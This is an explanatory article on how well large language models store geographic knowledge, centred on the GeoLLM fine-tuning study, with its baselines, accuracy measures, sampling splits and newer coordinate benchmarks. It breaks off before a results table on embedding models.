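# Geographic knowledge in large language models, compared with sentence embeddings and satellite nightlights

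## What it means for a language model to store geography, and how it is tested

A large language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that continues a piece of writing one small step at a time. Its geographic knowledge is the information about real places that it acquires in training, such as where a town is, how many people live there and how well off they are. The models discussed here were trained only on text, without maps or photographs.

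Researchers care whether language models store geography partly because it bears on a dispute over how much a program can learn about the world from words. It also matters in practice, because good figures on population and poverty are expensive to collect. Where surveys are missing, researchers have long used satellite images, especially of the light that towns give off at night (nightlights). A language model that already holds similar information would be a cheap alternative to these images, or an extra source to combine with them.

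### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's list based on the tokens before it. A token's list at a given layer is its hidden state. The model uses the token's hidden state at the last layer to compute the probability of each possible next token.

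All of this arithmetic depends on the weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in its training text. Llama 2, the Meta model family used in many of these experiments, has 7 billion weights in its smallest version and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The weights then stay fixed unless someone fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on labelled examples of a single task, such as a thousand villages with their wealth scores. The prompt, which is the text a user types in, changes the hidden states but not the weights.

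Embeddings also exist outside language models. A static word embedding represents each word with one list of numbers, which is computed from the words that tend to occur near it and stays the same in every sentence. A sentence embedding represents a whole piece of text with one list of numbers.

Language models can be expected to store geography in their weights. Barenholtz (2026) points out in *World Properties without World Models* that places in the same region share vocabulary about language, culture and weather. A model predicts the next word better if its weights capture those regularities. It is harder to show that a particular correct answer came from the weights.

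### Prompt, labels or weights

*GeoLLM* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2023) presents a method of fine-tuning language models on prompts built from map data. In one example, the prompt gives the coordinates of a spot in midtown Manhattan, its address, and the ten nearest named places with their distances. The fine-tuned model correctly rates the population density at 9.0 on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9.

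The model may have drawn on a great deal of text about New York, but it could also have used the distances in the prompt. All ten places listed there lie within 1.4 km of the location. In a prompt for Manchok, a settlement in Kaduna, Nigeria, the nearest listed place is 4.7 km away and most of the others are more than 10 km away. A program with no information about either country could learn from a few hundred labelled examples that shorter distances tend to go with denser populations. If the training examples include a location a few streets away, the model could also make a good estimate by copying its value.

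A correct prediction can come from the prompt, the training labels or the pretrained weights, and only information in the weights counts as stored knowledge. To tell these sources apart, Manvi and colleagues used the same labelled examples to train several methods without pretraining, as prompt-only baselines. One averages the values of the five nearest training places. Another, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees and uses the coordinates, distances and directions in the prompt. A further version of XGBoost adds word vectors trained from scratch on the place names. If a pretrained model beats these baselines, the difference must come from its weights.

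That inference is sound only if the baselines use all the information available in the prompt and labels. If a baseline misses some of it, the model's advantage overstates what the weights store. It is just as easy to underestimate what they store. As the number of labelled examples grows, test places have closer neighbours in the training data, so the gap between model and baseline narrows even though the weights have not changed. A small margin over a baseline with thousands of labels is therefore poor evidence that a model stores little. Comparisons at 100 or 1,000 examples are more informative.

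Chatbots in everyday use can draw on more than their weights to answer a geographic question. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) sorts the field by the source of the geographic information: recall from the weights, the model's own spatial reasoning, tools, or documents retrieved into the prompt. It argues for retrieval because stored figures become outdated. A test of stored knowledge has to disable tools and retrieval, since a model that can look up a census table can answer correctly without having the figures in its weights.

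### Predicting a property, decoding a position

The evidence is of two kinds, both mentioned in *Seeing Is Locating* (2026). Models predict socioeconomic indicators from a description of a location, and researchers decode the coordinates of named places from models' internal representations.

In a property-prediction experiment, the model receives a location and returns a number for population, wealth or home value, usually not in natural units. When the true values are unevenly spread, Manvi and colleagues sort them into 100 equally filled bins labelled 0.0 to 9.9, so a density of 9.0 means that roughly nine-tenths of the sampled places are less crowded. The model's stored knowledge is measured by how much better it predicts than a baseline trained on the same places that uses only the information in the prompt.

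Decoding skips the model's answer altogether. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of place names through Llama 2 and saved the hidden state at the last token of each name. They then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a coefficient and adds up the results to give a latitude or a longitude. The coefficients W are those that minimise

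‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where A holds the hidden states, Y the true coordinates, and λ sets a penalty on large coefficients, which discourages the probe from memorising its training places. The test is whether the probe also locates names that it did not train on.

The prompt is little more than a place's name, but the name can contain a lot of information about its location. About a quarter of the world places in that dataset had a state or province attached, and the researchers rephrased these in the form "Iowa's Dallas County". Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raise a subtler problem with the labels. Suppose the hidden state records only which country a place is in. The probe, which trains on true coordinates, can still learn the right latitude and longitude for each country and produce a decent world map. The model would then store country membership, and the geometry would come from the probe.

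For decoding, then, stored knowledge is what the hidden states contribute beyond the wording of the name and the geometry that the probe learns from its labels. Barenholtz adds a comparison that replaces the hidden states with static word embeddings. Unlike a prompt-only baseline, these embeddings carry geographic information of their own, because they also come from large bodies of text. If they match a language model, the model may still store plenty of geography, but fixed associations between words would be enough to explain the result without supposing an internal map.

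Even perfect decoding doesn't show that the model uses the information, because a probe can pick up a pattern that plays no part in the model's output. Property prediction is a better test of this, since the model itself has to produce the number.

### Where the true values come from

Each score compares predictions with "true" values, and several of the usual sources are themselves estimates.

The standard source for population is WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton. The grid that GeoLLM uses, WorldPop's *The spatial distribution of population in 2020* (2018), has cells about 1 km wide at the equator. WorldPop estimates the population of each cell from census totals for administrative districts, which it projects forward and then spreads over each district's cells. For instance, a district that grew from 100,000 to 120,000 people between 2000 and 2010 would get 144,000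 in 2020, assuming a constant growth rate. A machine-learning model divides each total among the cells using local data such as building density, distance to the city centre and, according to WorldPop's *Gridded Population Estimates*, the intensity of night-time lights.

WorldPop's use of night lights matters for any comparison between language models and nightlights. *Disaggregating Census Data for Population Mapping Using Random Forests* (Stevens, Gaughan and colleagues, 2015), which set out the method, reports that night lights were a significant predictor in every model tested. The layers prepared for the 2000–2020 grids include images from VIIRS, the satellite sensor that also supplies GeoLLM's nightlights baseline (Lloyd, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2019). A method that predicts WorldPop values from night lights is therefore partly recovering one of the grid's own inputs, which if anything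 favours the satellite in the population task. The grid also places some people in every land cell, inhabited or not, and WorldPop acknowledges in *Top-down estimation modelling* that it underestimates some urban populations as a result.

Data on wealth and living conditions in poorer countries usually come from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which interview households in clusters, each roughly a village or neighbourhood. GeoLLM takes four measures from these surveys, covering 48 countries: asset wealth, women's education, sanitation and women's body mass index. To protect the people interviewed, the survey organisers move every cluster's coordinates at random before releasing the data. The DHS Program's *GPS Data Collection* gives the limits as 2 km for urban clusters and 5 km for rural ones, with 1% of rural clusters moving by up to 10 km. A prompt for a village may therefore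 list the places around an empty field some kilometres away, and a satellite image may be centred on that field. This limits the accuracy of any method that uses the published coordinates.

New surveys have become less certain. USAID, the American aid agency, stopped funding the DHS Program in February 2025, and the programme now depends on a three-year emergency grant from the Gates Foundation. The existing data remain free.

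In the United States, population, mean income and the ratio of Hispanic to non-Hispanic residents come from the Census Bureau by ZIP Code Tabulation Area. The U.S. Census Bureau's *ZIP Code Tabulation Areas (ZCTAs)* explains that the bureau gives each census block the ZIP code that most of its addresses share, then joins blocks with the same code into an area. These areas differ slightly from postal ZIP codes, which are sets of delivery points with no boundaries. GeoLLM uses the centre of each area as its location.

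Home values come from the property company Zillow, whose *Housing Data* defines its index as the typical value of homes between the 35th and 65th percentiles in an area. The index covers homes whether or not they have sold, so Zillow builds it from its own neural network's estimates. A language model that scores well on this task has therefore matched another model's estimates, which follow sale prices, rather than the sale prices themselves.

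### Three measures of accuracy

Papers in this field report accuracy as r², R² or Spearman rank correlation, and the three can disagree badly. Imagine four towns with known wealth scores and a method that predicts them:

| | Town A | Town B | Town C | Town D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Prediction | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Squared correlation (r²), the square of Pearson's correlation, measures how closely the predictions follow a straight line when plotted against the true values. Here each prediction is half the true score plus four, so the points fall exactly on a line and r² is 1, the highest possible value. Yet the predicted wealth score for the poorest town is more than twice its true score.

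Explained variance, R², penalises that. It is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared distances of the true values from their mean. The errors are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 14. The true scores have a mean of 5, and their squared distances from it add up to 20, so R² is 1 − 14/20, or 0.30. Answering 5 for every town would score 0, and worse predictions would score below 0. For the same predictions, R² is never higher than r².

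Spearman rank correlation depends only on the order of the values. It is 1 in this example and would still be 1 if the prediction for Town D rose from 8 to 20, but r² would drop to 0.71 and R² to −6.9.

Ranking districts correctly may be enough to pick out the poorest ones, but an agency that wants to know how many people live somewhere needs a good R². Manvi and colleagues report r² because the earlier satellite studies did, while Gurnee and Tegmark report R² and Spearman correlation, so scores of 0.7 in the two papers are not equivalent.

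### Random splits and held-out countries

The choice of test places matters as much as the choice of measure. Most experiments use a random split, training on a random subset of places and testing on the rest. GeoLLM tests on 2,000 places per task this way and checks that none of them appears in the training set. But with a random split, nearly every test place shares a country with some training places, and for some targets, knowing the country is almost enough to predict the answer. Barenholtz scored a baseline that received only the true country of each place and predicted the average position of that country's training places. It reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Hidden states that encode only the country could therefore score very high on a random split.

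A held-out-country test leaves all of one country's examples out of training and then tests on that country. If the country is Kenya, the labels provide no local information, but the language model's weights still reflect whatever its pretraining text contained about Kenya. A lack of local labels is also realistic for property prediction, since the countries that most need estimates often have no recent survey.

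Decoding results are harder to interpret because the probe has to learn how to convert the model's internal numbers into degrees, and that conversion may not work for regions outside its training data. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, probes of every representation he tested, including Llama 2's hidden states, predicted the missing coordinates less accurately than their average would have. Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country at a time and found that the probe placed the missing countries in about the right position relative to the others but at the wrong absolute coordinates. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own spatial layout and the probe only memorises the conversion, but conceded that markers for regions larger or smaller than countries could produce the same pattern.

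## How a prompt built from map data draws out what the model knows

A model can use what it has stored about a place only if the prompt identifies the place. When Manvi and colleagues fine-tuned language models in 2023 to predict population density from latitude and longitude alone, GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, did badly and Llama 2 learned nothing. Their method, GeoLLM, adds the names of real places to the coordinates in the prompt, and the same models then did far better.

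### The prompt and the label

A GeoLLM prompt begins with the latitude and longitude, rounded to five decimal places, or about a metre on the ground. Next comes an address, which the researchers get by running the coordinates through Nominatim, a program that searches OpenStreetMap, the free, volunteer-maintained map. The address names whatever contains that point, from the building or neighbourhood up to the country. The prompt then lists the ten nearest named places within 100 km, each with its distance and one of eight compass directions. The last line names the quantity and the scale, for instance "Asset Wealth (On a Scale from 0.0 to 9.9):", and the model continues with a number.

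Google's map data performed better in tests but was too expensive. Adding more detail about the task to the prompt, such as the name of the dataset, generally didn't help.

The number has to be text because most of these models produce only text. If the true values are spread fairly evenly, the researchers rescale them to a range of 0.0 to 9.9. Otherwise they sort them into the 100 equally filled bins described earlier. A scale this fine worked better than a coarse one such as 1 to 5. For the world population task, they also sampled populous grid cells more heavily, because a plain random sample would have been mostly nearly empty land. The bins therefore rank each place against a sample weighted towards towns and cities.

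A language model writes "9.0" as three tokens, and standard training rewards it only for the probability it gives to exactly those tokens. If the right answer is 9.0, a model that leans towards 8.9 gets the same penalty as one that leans equally strongly towards 2.9. Most of the baselines predict the quantity directly and don't have this problem, so GeoLLM's language models start at a disadvantage.

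### Fine-tuning the models

Manvi and colleagues fine-tuned four models. RoBERTa is an older model with 125 million weights, and they adjusted all of them. It reads the whole prompt and outputs a single number, which they round to the nearest bin. GPT-2, which is about the same size, writes its answer as text, as do Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

The researchers used the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Because retraining all of them is expensive, they used QLoRA, which freezes the original weights, compresses them to 4 bits each and trains 33 million extra ones. This took under two hours on one graphics processor for 10,000 examples, though the researchers warn that the compression may degrade some of the stored knowledge. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's paid service, whose inner workings are secret, for about $0.67 with 100 examples, $5 with 1,000 and $33 with 10,000.

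Llama 2 performed better when it was fine-tuned to predict every token of the prompt and the label, as in pretraining, than when it was trained only on the label. The researchers suggest that a model learns something useful by predicting the address from the coordinates, or the nearby places from the address. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Training on the full prompt also means that a little of the information the fine-tuned model uses may come from the map data in its training prompts, although a thousand prompts contain very little text compared with the 2 trillion tokens of pretraining.

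RoBERTa had almost four times as many trainable weights as Llama 2 and still did worse. Manvi and colleagues conclude that Llama 2's advantage comes from its frozen weights. I find no reason to doubt the

 inference, although those weights also hold a general skill at reading structured text, which is separate from facts about places.

They also tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without any fine-tuning. For each test place, they put ten solved examples in the prompt, using the training places nearest to it. These long prompts were expensive, so they tested on 200 places instead of 2,000 and scored the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 again on the same 200. The scores are squared correlations (r²):

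| Task | GPT-3.5, ten examples | GPT-4, ten examples | GPT-3.5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population density, world | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Asset wealth, DHS countries | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Population, United States | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Home value, United States | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

The comparison isn't quite even because the fine-tuned model was trained on 1,000 or 10,000 labelled places, while the others were given only ten at a time. Those ten were neighbours, so their labels were probably similar and covered little of the scale. Some of the ten-example scores can be approached with hardly any stored knowledge. On asset wealth, averaging the five nearest training places reached 0.59 on the full test set, close to GPT-3.5's 0.62. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks and came close to the fine-tuned model on home values. Manvi and colleagues expected a fine-tuned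 GPT-4 to do better still, but did not train one.

### What each part of the prompt contributes

The Manhattan prompt shows the effect of the map data. Its coordinates, 40.76208 and −73.98042, fall on Sixth Avenue. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 given only these coordinates rated the population density at 5.2, near the middle of the scale, where a model with no information might put any place. It gave the correct rating of 9.0 when it was given the full prompt, which has an address starting with "Calyon Building, 6th Avenue" and a list that includes the Theater District and Columbus Circle.

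GPT-3.5 had plenty of relevant information, but prompting it with coordinates did not draw that information out. When asked to describe "6th Avenue, Manhattan, New York", it wrote a paragraph about skyscrapers and a constant flow of people.

One hand-picked example proves little, so Manvi and colleagues ran an ablation, which means removing parts of the prompt and measuring how much worse the results get. They used the world population task with 1,000 labelled examples:

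| Prompt contains | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Address and nearby places | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Coordinates and nearby places | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Coordinates and address | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Nearby places only | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Address only | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Coordinates only | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Once the prompt includes the names, the coordinates add almost nothing. Dropping them lowers GPT-3.5's score by 0.01 and leaves Llama 2's unchanged, differences too small to mean much in a single experiment without error margins. The list of nearby places helps most, and by itself it gets GPT-3.5 to 0.65. The address helps less, but adding it to the list still raises Llama 2 from 0.51 to 0.63.

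The coordinates are probably redundant because ten names with distances and directions already fix a location quite precisely. *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models* (2025) tests the opposite direction, from a written description of a location to its coordinates. It uses a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, which is about the size of the smallest Llama 2. The model placed 85% of the New York descriptions and 70% of the New Zealand ones within 10 km of the true point. Longer descriptions, which mention more places, tended to have smaller errors, and the model combined several names with their distances and directions instead of matching a single name.

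Listing more nearby places in the prompt doesn't always help, though. *Geolocation Representation from Large Language Models are Generic Enhancers for Spatio-Temporal Learning* (2024) uses a similar prompt to turn locations into vectors for other prediction models. With too few nearby places, the prompt held too little geographic information, and with too many, the lists for neighbouring locations became nearly the same.

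### Does the map data give the answer away?

One objection is that GeoLLM's success may come from OpenStreetMap rather than the model's knowledge, because the spacing of named places is already a strong clue to population density. The listed places are about 200 times as densely packed in the Manhattan prompt as in the prompt for Manchok, a settlement in Nigeria.

XGBoost, the decision-tree baseline given the prompt's numbers, could use that spacing. With the same 1,000 places it reached an r² of 0.32, compared with 0.73 for GPT-3.5. Adding word vectors trained on the place names raised its r² only to 0.34. So the map data reveals part of the answer, but GPT-3.5 gets far more of it from the same prompt.

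The address-only prompt is a useful check because it contains no distances. GPT-3.5 reached 0.57 with it, well above XGBoost with all the numbers. But the form of an address also gives clues. The Manhattan address has eight parts, including a building and a street, while the one for Manchok is just "Manchok, Kaura, Kaduna, Nigeria". A model that has read many addresses could guess that a numbered avenue means a city without knowing anything about that avenue. It would then be using stored knowledge of how addresses work, not of the place itself.

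None of the ablations separates what the model knows from the information in the prompt. A prompt with the same distances but invented names would have shown how much the real names matter. The best evidence that they do matter is that models given identical text scored very differently. With the address alone, RoBERTa scored 0.28, Llama 2 0.48 and GPT-3.5 0.57. With the full prompt, GPT-2 scored only 0.18, worse than XGBoost. If the prompt contained most of the information needed, models with such different pretraining should have had closer scores.

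### Why names work better than numbers

Pretraining text is mostly about named things. Thousands of sentences mention Columbus Circle, and learning to predict them can teach a model what the area is like. Very few, if any, contain the string "40.76208, −73.98042". A name in the prompt therefore appears in much the same form as in the training text, while a random point given to five decimal places is almost certainly new to the model.

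The model could still work out roughly where the point is if it treated the digits as a position. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why this is hard in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*. The model splits a coordinate into tokens, and how similar two coordinates' tokens are doesn't reliably show how close the places are. Latitudes 39.999 and 40.001 are about 200 metres apart but start with different digits. Removing the minus sign from the Manhattan longitude hardly changes the text but moves the point to Kyrgyzstan.

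They fine-tuned three recent open models to describe a location in Los Angeles or London from its position, using text from Airbnb listings. On locations from the training set, coordinates written as text worked best overall. In areas left out of training, the models usually did better with a continuous code, a list of numbers designed to reflect position, in place of the text. For one model in Los Angeles, this raised similarity to the real descriptions from 0.533 to 0.552, while copying from the nearest listings scored 0.521. These gains are small, but they fit the idea that a model can learn a written coordinate as a label for one location, which helps it recall that location but helps less with nearby streets.

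### Newer models and raw coordinates

Better models no longer fail completely with coordinates as Llama 2 did, at least at the scale of countries. Stillman and Kruspe (2025), in *Biased Geolocation in LLMs*, picked 20 random points in each of 177 countries and asked four open models which country each point was in. Llama 2 7B got an average of 1.4 out of 20 right, which is consistent with its score of zero in the GeoLLM ablation. Llama 3.1 8B, which is newer but barely larger, got 8.1. Larger models did not always do better, since Llama 3.3 70B got only 3.6.

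The blog post *How Does a Blind Model See the Earth?* (2025), by an author who goes by henry, shows the improvement on maps. They plot dozens of models' answers when asked whether points about two degrees apart are over land or water. The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series answered "land" everywhere. The map from the 7-billion-weight model had smooth blobs in place of the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania, and those from the largest models had recognisable coastlines. A model that had only memorised the coordinates of towns should have produced spikes of land around them, so the blobs suggest some rough sense of distance. The author deliberately did not score the maps, so these are visual impressions.

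In *The World As Large Language Models See It*, Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025) laid a grid of 840 points over Austria and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which federal state each point was in. GPT-4o was right for 81% of the points and Gemini for 86%, while always answering "Lower Austria", the state with the most points, would have been right for 23%. But GPT-4o got more than half of the points in Salzburg wrong.

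In the broadest test, *GPSBench*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) gave 14 models the coordinates of towns and cities around the world and asked them to name the place. Depending on the model, 59–97% of the answers had the right country, 26–73% the right province and only 1–23% the right city. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at all three levels. When the models got the city wrong, they often named a bigger one nearby. For example, GPT-4.1 answered Akure for a point in Emure-Ekiti, Nigeria. The city scores are somewhat harsh, since a neighbouring municipality counts as wrong. Most models also ran with reasoning off or low, and stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are better read as a lower bound on what models can do now.

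Arithmetic is not the obstacle, since the same models scored 91% on average at computing the distance between two coordinate pairs. Coordinates can also correct a model's stored geography. GPT-4.1 answered 9 of 22 questions about the direction between two cities correctly from the names alone, and 14 when the prompt included the coordinates. One common mistake was to place Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, presumably because Canada is north of the United States.

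Truong and colleagues also shifted the coordinates by random amounts of up to about a kilometre, and accuracy barely changed. They take this as evidence that the models don't rely on memorised coordinates, but it only rules out dependence on exact strings. A one-kilometre shift changes a coordinate only at about the second decimal place, so a model that had memorised "48.9, 2.4 is Paris" would still pass the test.

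Fine-tuning on 34,680 examples from across the benchmark raised the share of points for which Qwen3-30B named the right city only slightly, from 0.8% to 1.7%. A few thousand labels can teach a model a scale or an output format, but not the names of towns it has never connected with their coordinates.

None of these tests repeated GeoLLM's ablation, so it is unclear how far above 0.22 a newer model would score on population density with coordinates alone. Knowing the province should help, but density varies enormously within a province. To tell a city centre from farmland 20 km away, a model has to locate the point much more precisely than most of these models could. An address from OpenStreetMap supplies that precision.

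## Comparison with neighbouring data points and sentence embeddings

GPT-3.5 predicts population density much better than XGBoost does from the same prompt. To see how much of such an advantage comes from stored knowledge, Manvi and colleagues compared the language models on nine tasks with three baselines that use only the prompt. They also added one baseline that uses sentence embeddings from an older pretrained model and another that uses satellite nightlights.

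### What each baseline does

The simplest baseline, nearest neighbours, averages the values of the five closest training places without using the address or place names. It is a strong baseline because neighbouring villages tend to have similar wealth. A language model that only matched it would provide no evidence that it stores geographic knowledge.

XGBoost uses the prompt's coordinates, distances and directions. It builds small decision trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. One tree might split places by whether their tenth-nearest name is within 2 km, and another by latitude. If the spacing of names on OpenStreetMap were enough to predict the answer, XGBoost should pick up much of that pattern.

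The third baseline, XGBoost-FT, uses the address and place names in each prompt as well as the numbers. FastText, an open-source tool, turns this text into a vector for XGBoost. It is trained only on the text of the task's own dataset, so it adds no outside information. With enough examples, the trees could learn that addresses containing "Manhattan" tend to have high density. In principle, this is the strictest of the three prompt-only baselines, since it is the only one that receives everything in the prompt.

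The fourth baseline uses sentence embeddings from BERT, a model with 110 million weights that Google released in 2018. BERT turns the address and place names into a vector, and a small two-layer neural network combines it with the coordinates, distances and directions. This is the only one of the four baselines with a pretrained component, and it shows what an off-the-shelf text embedding can do without fine-tuning a large model.

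Manvi and colleagues fine-tuned two small pretrained models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on the full prompts. These help to show whether any pretrained model is good enough or whether large ones do better.

### Scores with 1,000 labelled examples

These are the squared correlations (r²) on the nine tasks:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | RoBERTa | XGBoost-FT | XGBoost | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
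| Population density, world | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Asset wealth, DHS countries | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Women's education, DHS countries | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sanitation, DHS countries | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Women's body mass index, DHS countries | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Population, United States | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
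| Mean income, United States | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Hispanic ratio, United States | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Home value, United States | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| **Average** | **0.68** | **0.57** | **0.45** | **0.37** | **0.40** | **0.39** |

Over the same nine tasks, the network using BERT embeddings averaged 0.41 and GPT-2 only 0.12.

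Manvi and colleagues report a 70% improvement over baselines that use neighbours or information from the prompt, based on GPT-3.5's average of 0.68 compared with XGBoost's 0.40. The improvement is 76% over nearest neighbours and about 65% over BERT embeddings.

XGBoost has the best average of the three prompt-only baselines, but nearest neighbours beat it on home value, mean income, body mass index and the Hispanic ratio. Taking the best prompt-only score on each task raises the average to 0.42 and lowers GPT-3.5's gain to about 60%. This slightly overstates the baselines' performance because the winners are chosen after seeing the test results, so the fair figure is probably between 60% and 70%.

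The improvement also looks larger as a percentage gain in r² than as a reduction in error. Averaged over the nine tasks, GPT-3.5's predictions were off by 1.03 points on the scale from 0.0 to 9.9, compared with 1.58 for XGBoost and 1.59 for both nearest neighbours and BERT embeddings. GPT-3.5's error was about a third lower than theirs.

XGBoost-FT did worse on average than plain XGBoost, even though it had more information. Few names recur in 1,000 prompts, so the word vectors probably gave the trees more noise to fit than signal. With 10,000 examples, XGBoost-FT matched or beat XGBoost on all five tasks that had that many. A baseline that gets worse when given more information is not using all of it, so part of GPT-3.5's lead may come from using the prompt better rather than from facts stored in its weights.

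### Where the lead is large and where it is small

Manvi and colleagues found some of the biggest differences between methods on home values, where GPT-3.5 was off by 0.74 points on average and the network using BERT embeddings by 1.72. Averaging the five nearest training ZIP codes gave an error of 1.44, so part of the gap between GPT-3.5 and the BERT network reflects how poorly that network used location. GPT-3.5's r² was 0.28 higher than the nearest-neighbour average's.

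The lead over the best prompt-only baseline is largest on the two population tasks, at 0.43 for the United States and 0.39 for the world. On body mass index it is only 0.08. This is probably because population density changes much more quickly with distance. It can fall by a factor of a hundred between a town centre and the fields outside it, so a labelled place 50 km away is little help in predicting either. Women's body mass index differs mostly between countries and broad regions, so neighbouring places predict it well.

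With 10,000 examples, the methods perform almost equally well on body mass index. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both reached an r² of 0.63, RoBERTa 0.60, XGBoost 0.59 and nearest neighbours 0.58. On the 0.0–9.9 scale, the average error was 0.37 for GPT-3.5 and 0.39 for nearest neighbours. GPT-3.5 may still have some knowledge of nutrition. Manvi and colleagues suggest that the random shifts in the published survey coordinates make a high r² harder to reach on all four DHS tasks.

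### Training places close to test places

GeoLLM splits its places at random, so a test place can lie close to a training place. Researchers in environmental mapping have argued for years over whether this makes test scores too high. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) shows that when data are clustered, a random split leaves test points much closer to training points than the places the model will have to predict are. A common remedy is to keep a minimum distance between training and test points.

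*Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021) argues instead that if the test places are a probability sample of the mapped area (every place had a known chance of selection), the accuracy estimate is valid without any correction for nearness.

Whether a random split is a suitable test of GeoLLM depends on what the predictions are for. It is a reasonable test of how well the method fills gaps between surveyed villages, but much weaker evidence of how well it would work in a country with no survey.

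If training points were scattered at random, the average distance from a new point to its nearest neighbour would be half the square root of the area per point. That is about 180 km for 1,000 points over the inhabited continents, about 60 km for 10,000, and about 45 km for 1,000 points in the mainland United States. The real distances are shorter because the samples cluster where people live, but with 1,000 examples most test places in the world population task are probably still in a different town from any training place, which fits the nearest-neighbour score of 0.11 on that task.

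If close neighbours explained GPT-3.5's lead, the lead should grow as more training places are added and the distances shrink. On world population density it does the opposite:

| Labelled examples | GPT-3.5 | Best prompt-only baseline | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

The most convincing evidence comes from comparing models trained on different amounts of data. On population density, GPT-3.5 with 100 examples beat every prompt-only baseline trained on 10,000. A hundred labels spread over the world can teach a model the scale and roughly what a dense place looks like in a prompt, but hardly anything about particular towns. On eight of the nine tasks, GPT-3.5 beat all of these baselines even when they had ten times as many labels. The exception is body mass index, where it scored 0.58 with 1,000 examples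 and the best baseline scored 0.59 with 10,000.

Nearness could still inflate the scores at larger sample sizes through an effect that the baselines don't capture. Two locations a few kilometres apart share some names in their lists of nearby places. In fine-tuning, a language model could learn from the labels that prompts mentioning Kagoro, a town near Manchok, go with low wealth, and then apply this to a nearby test village. XGBoost-FT could do the same in principle, but its word vectors are poor.

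Testing on countries kept out of training would settle how much this matters, but Manvi and colleagues didn't do that. Chu and colleagues kept whole areas of Los Angeles and London out of training, but their prompts gave positions without place names, so they tested only coordinates. Before fine-tuning, two of their three models described locations in these cities less accurately than a training description picked at random did.

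### BERT embeddings as a yardstick

BERT learned from a large body of text, so its embeddings may contain some geographic knowledge. The gap between GPT-3.5 and the BERT network therefore measures, at best, how much more of this knowledge GPT-3.5 stores than BERT, and it may understate GPT-3.5's total.

*Location-Aware Language Models via Secondary Embeddings* (2026) compared distances between BERT's vectors with real distances. The correlation was only about 0.3 for the larger version of BERT, and training with location information raised it to 0.55. Part of each vector could still contain geographic information that a neural network could learn to extract, but the BERT network in GeoLLM didn't extract much. Its errors were smaller than XGBoost's on world population (1.81 against 1.92) but larger on home values (1.72 against 1.63) and the Hispanic ratio (1.66 against 1.48).

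Newer embedding models do encode geography. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) found it in text-embedding-004, a Google model available only through an online service. They embedded the names of well-known places and chose two pairs from opposite ends of the map. They subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, then added the two differences to get a direction that should run from south to north. They found a west-to-east direction the same way. They then scored every place by how closely its vector pointed in each direction. The south-to-north scores had a correlation of 0.80 with latitude, and the west-to-east scores had a correlation of 0.94 with longitude.

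Two pairs of places don't hold enough information to produce a map of the world, so the ordering has to come from the embeddings. Some of the ordering may come from the wording of the names, for example when a name is in a language typical of one region. The Statue of Liberty ended up far from New York, perhaps because of its many replicas or the ordinary words in its name. The places were famous, and chosen partly for their Wikipedia traffic, so these results are close to a best case.

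BERT is also a weak representative of sentence embeddings because its developers trained it to fill in missing words. Later models such as Sentence-BERT needed extra training to produce vectors that represent a whole text. A fair version of GeoLLM's comparison would use an embedding model designed to do this.

### Newer embedding models on similar tasks

*Geolocation Representation from Large Language Models are Generic Enhancers for Spatio-Temporal Learning* comes closest to this comparison. The researchers gave five models the same address and list of nearby places for up to 100,000 locations around the world. Three of them are embedding models: a version of BERT with adjusted vectors, and GTE-large and GTE-Qwen2 7B from Alibaba. The other two are ordinary language models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B, whose hidden states at the last layer the researchers averaged into one vector per location.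 They then fitted a linear formula from the vectors to each quantity, so no model was fine-tuned. The scores are explained variance (R²):

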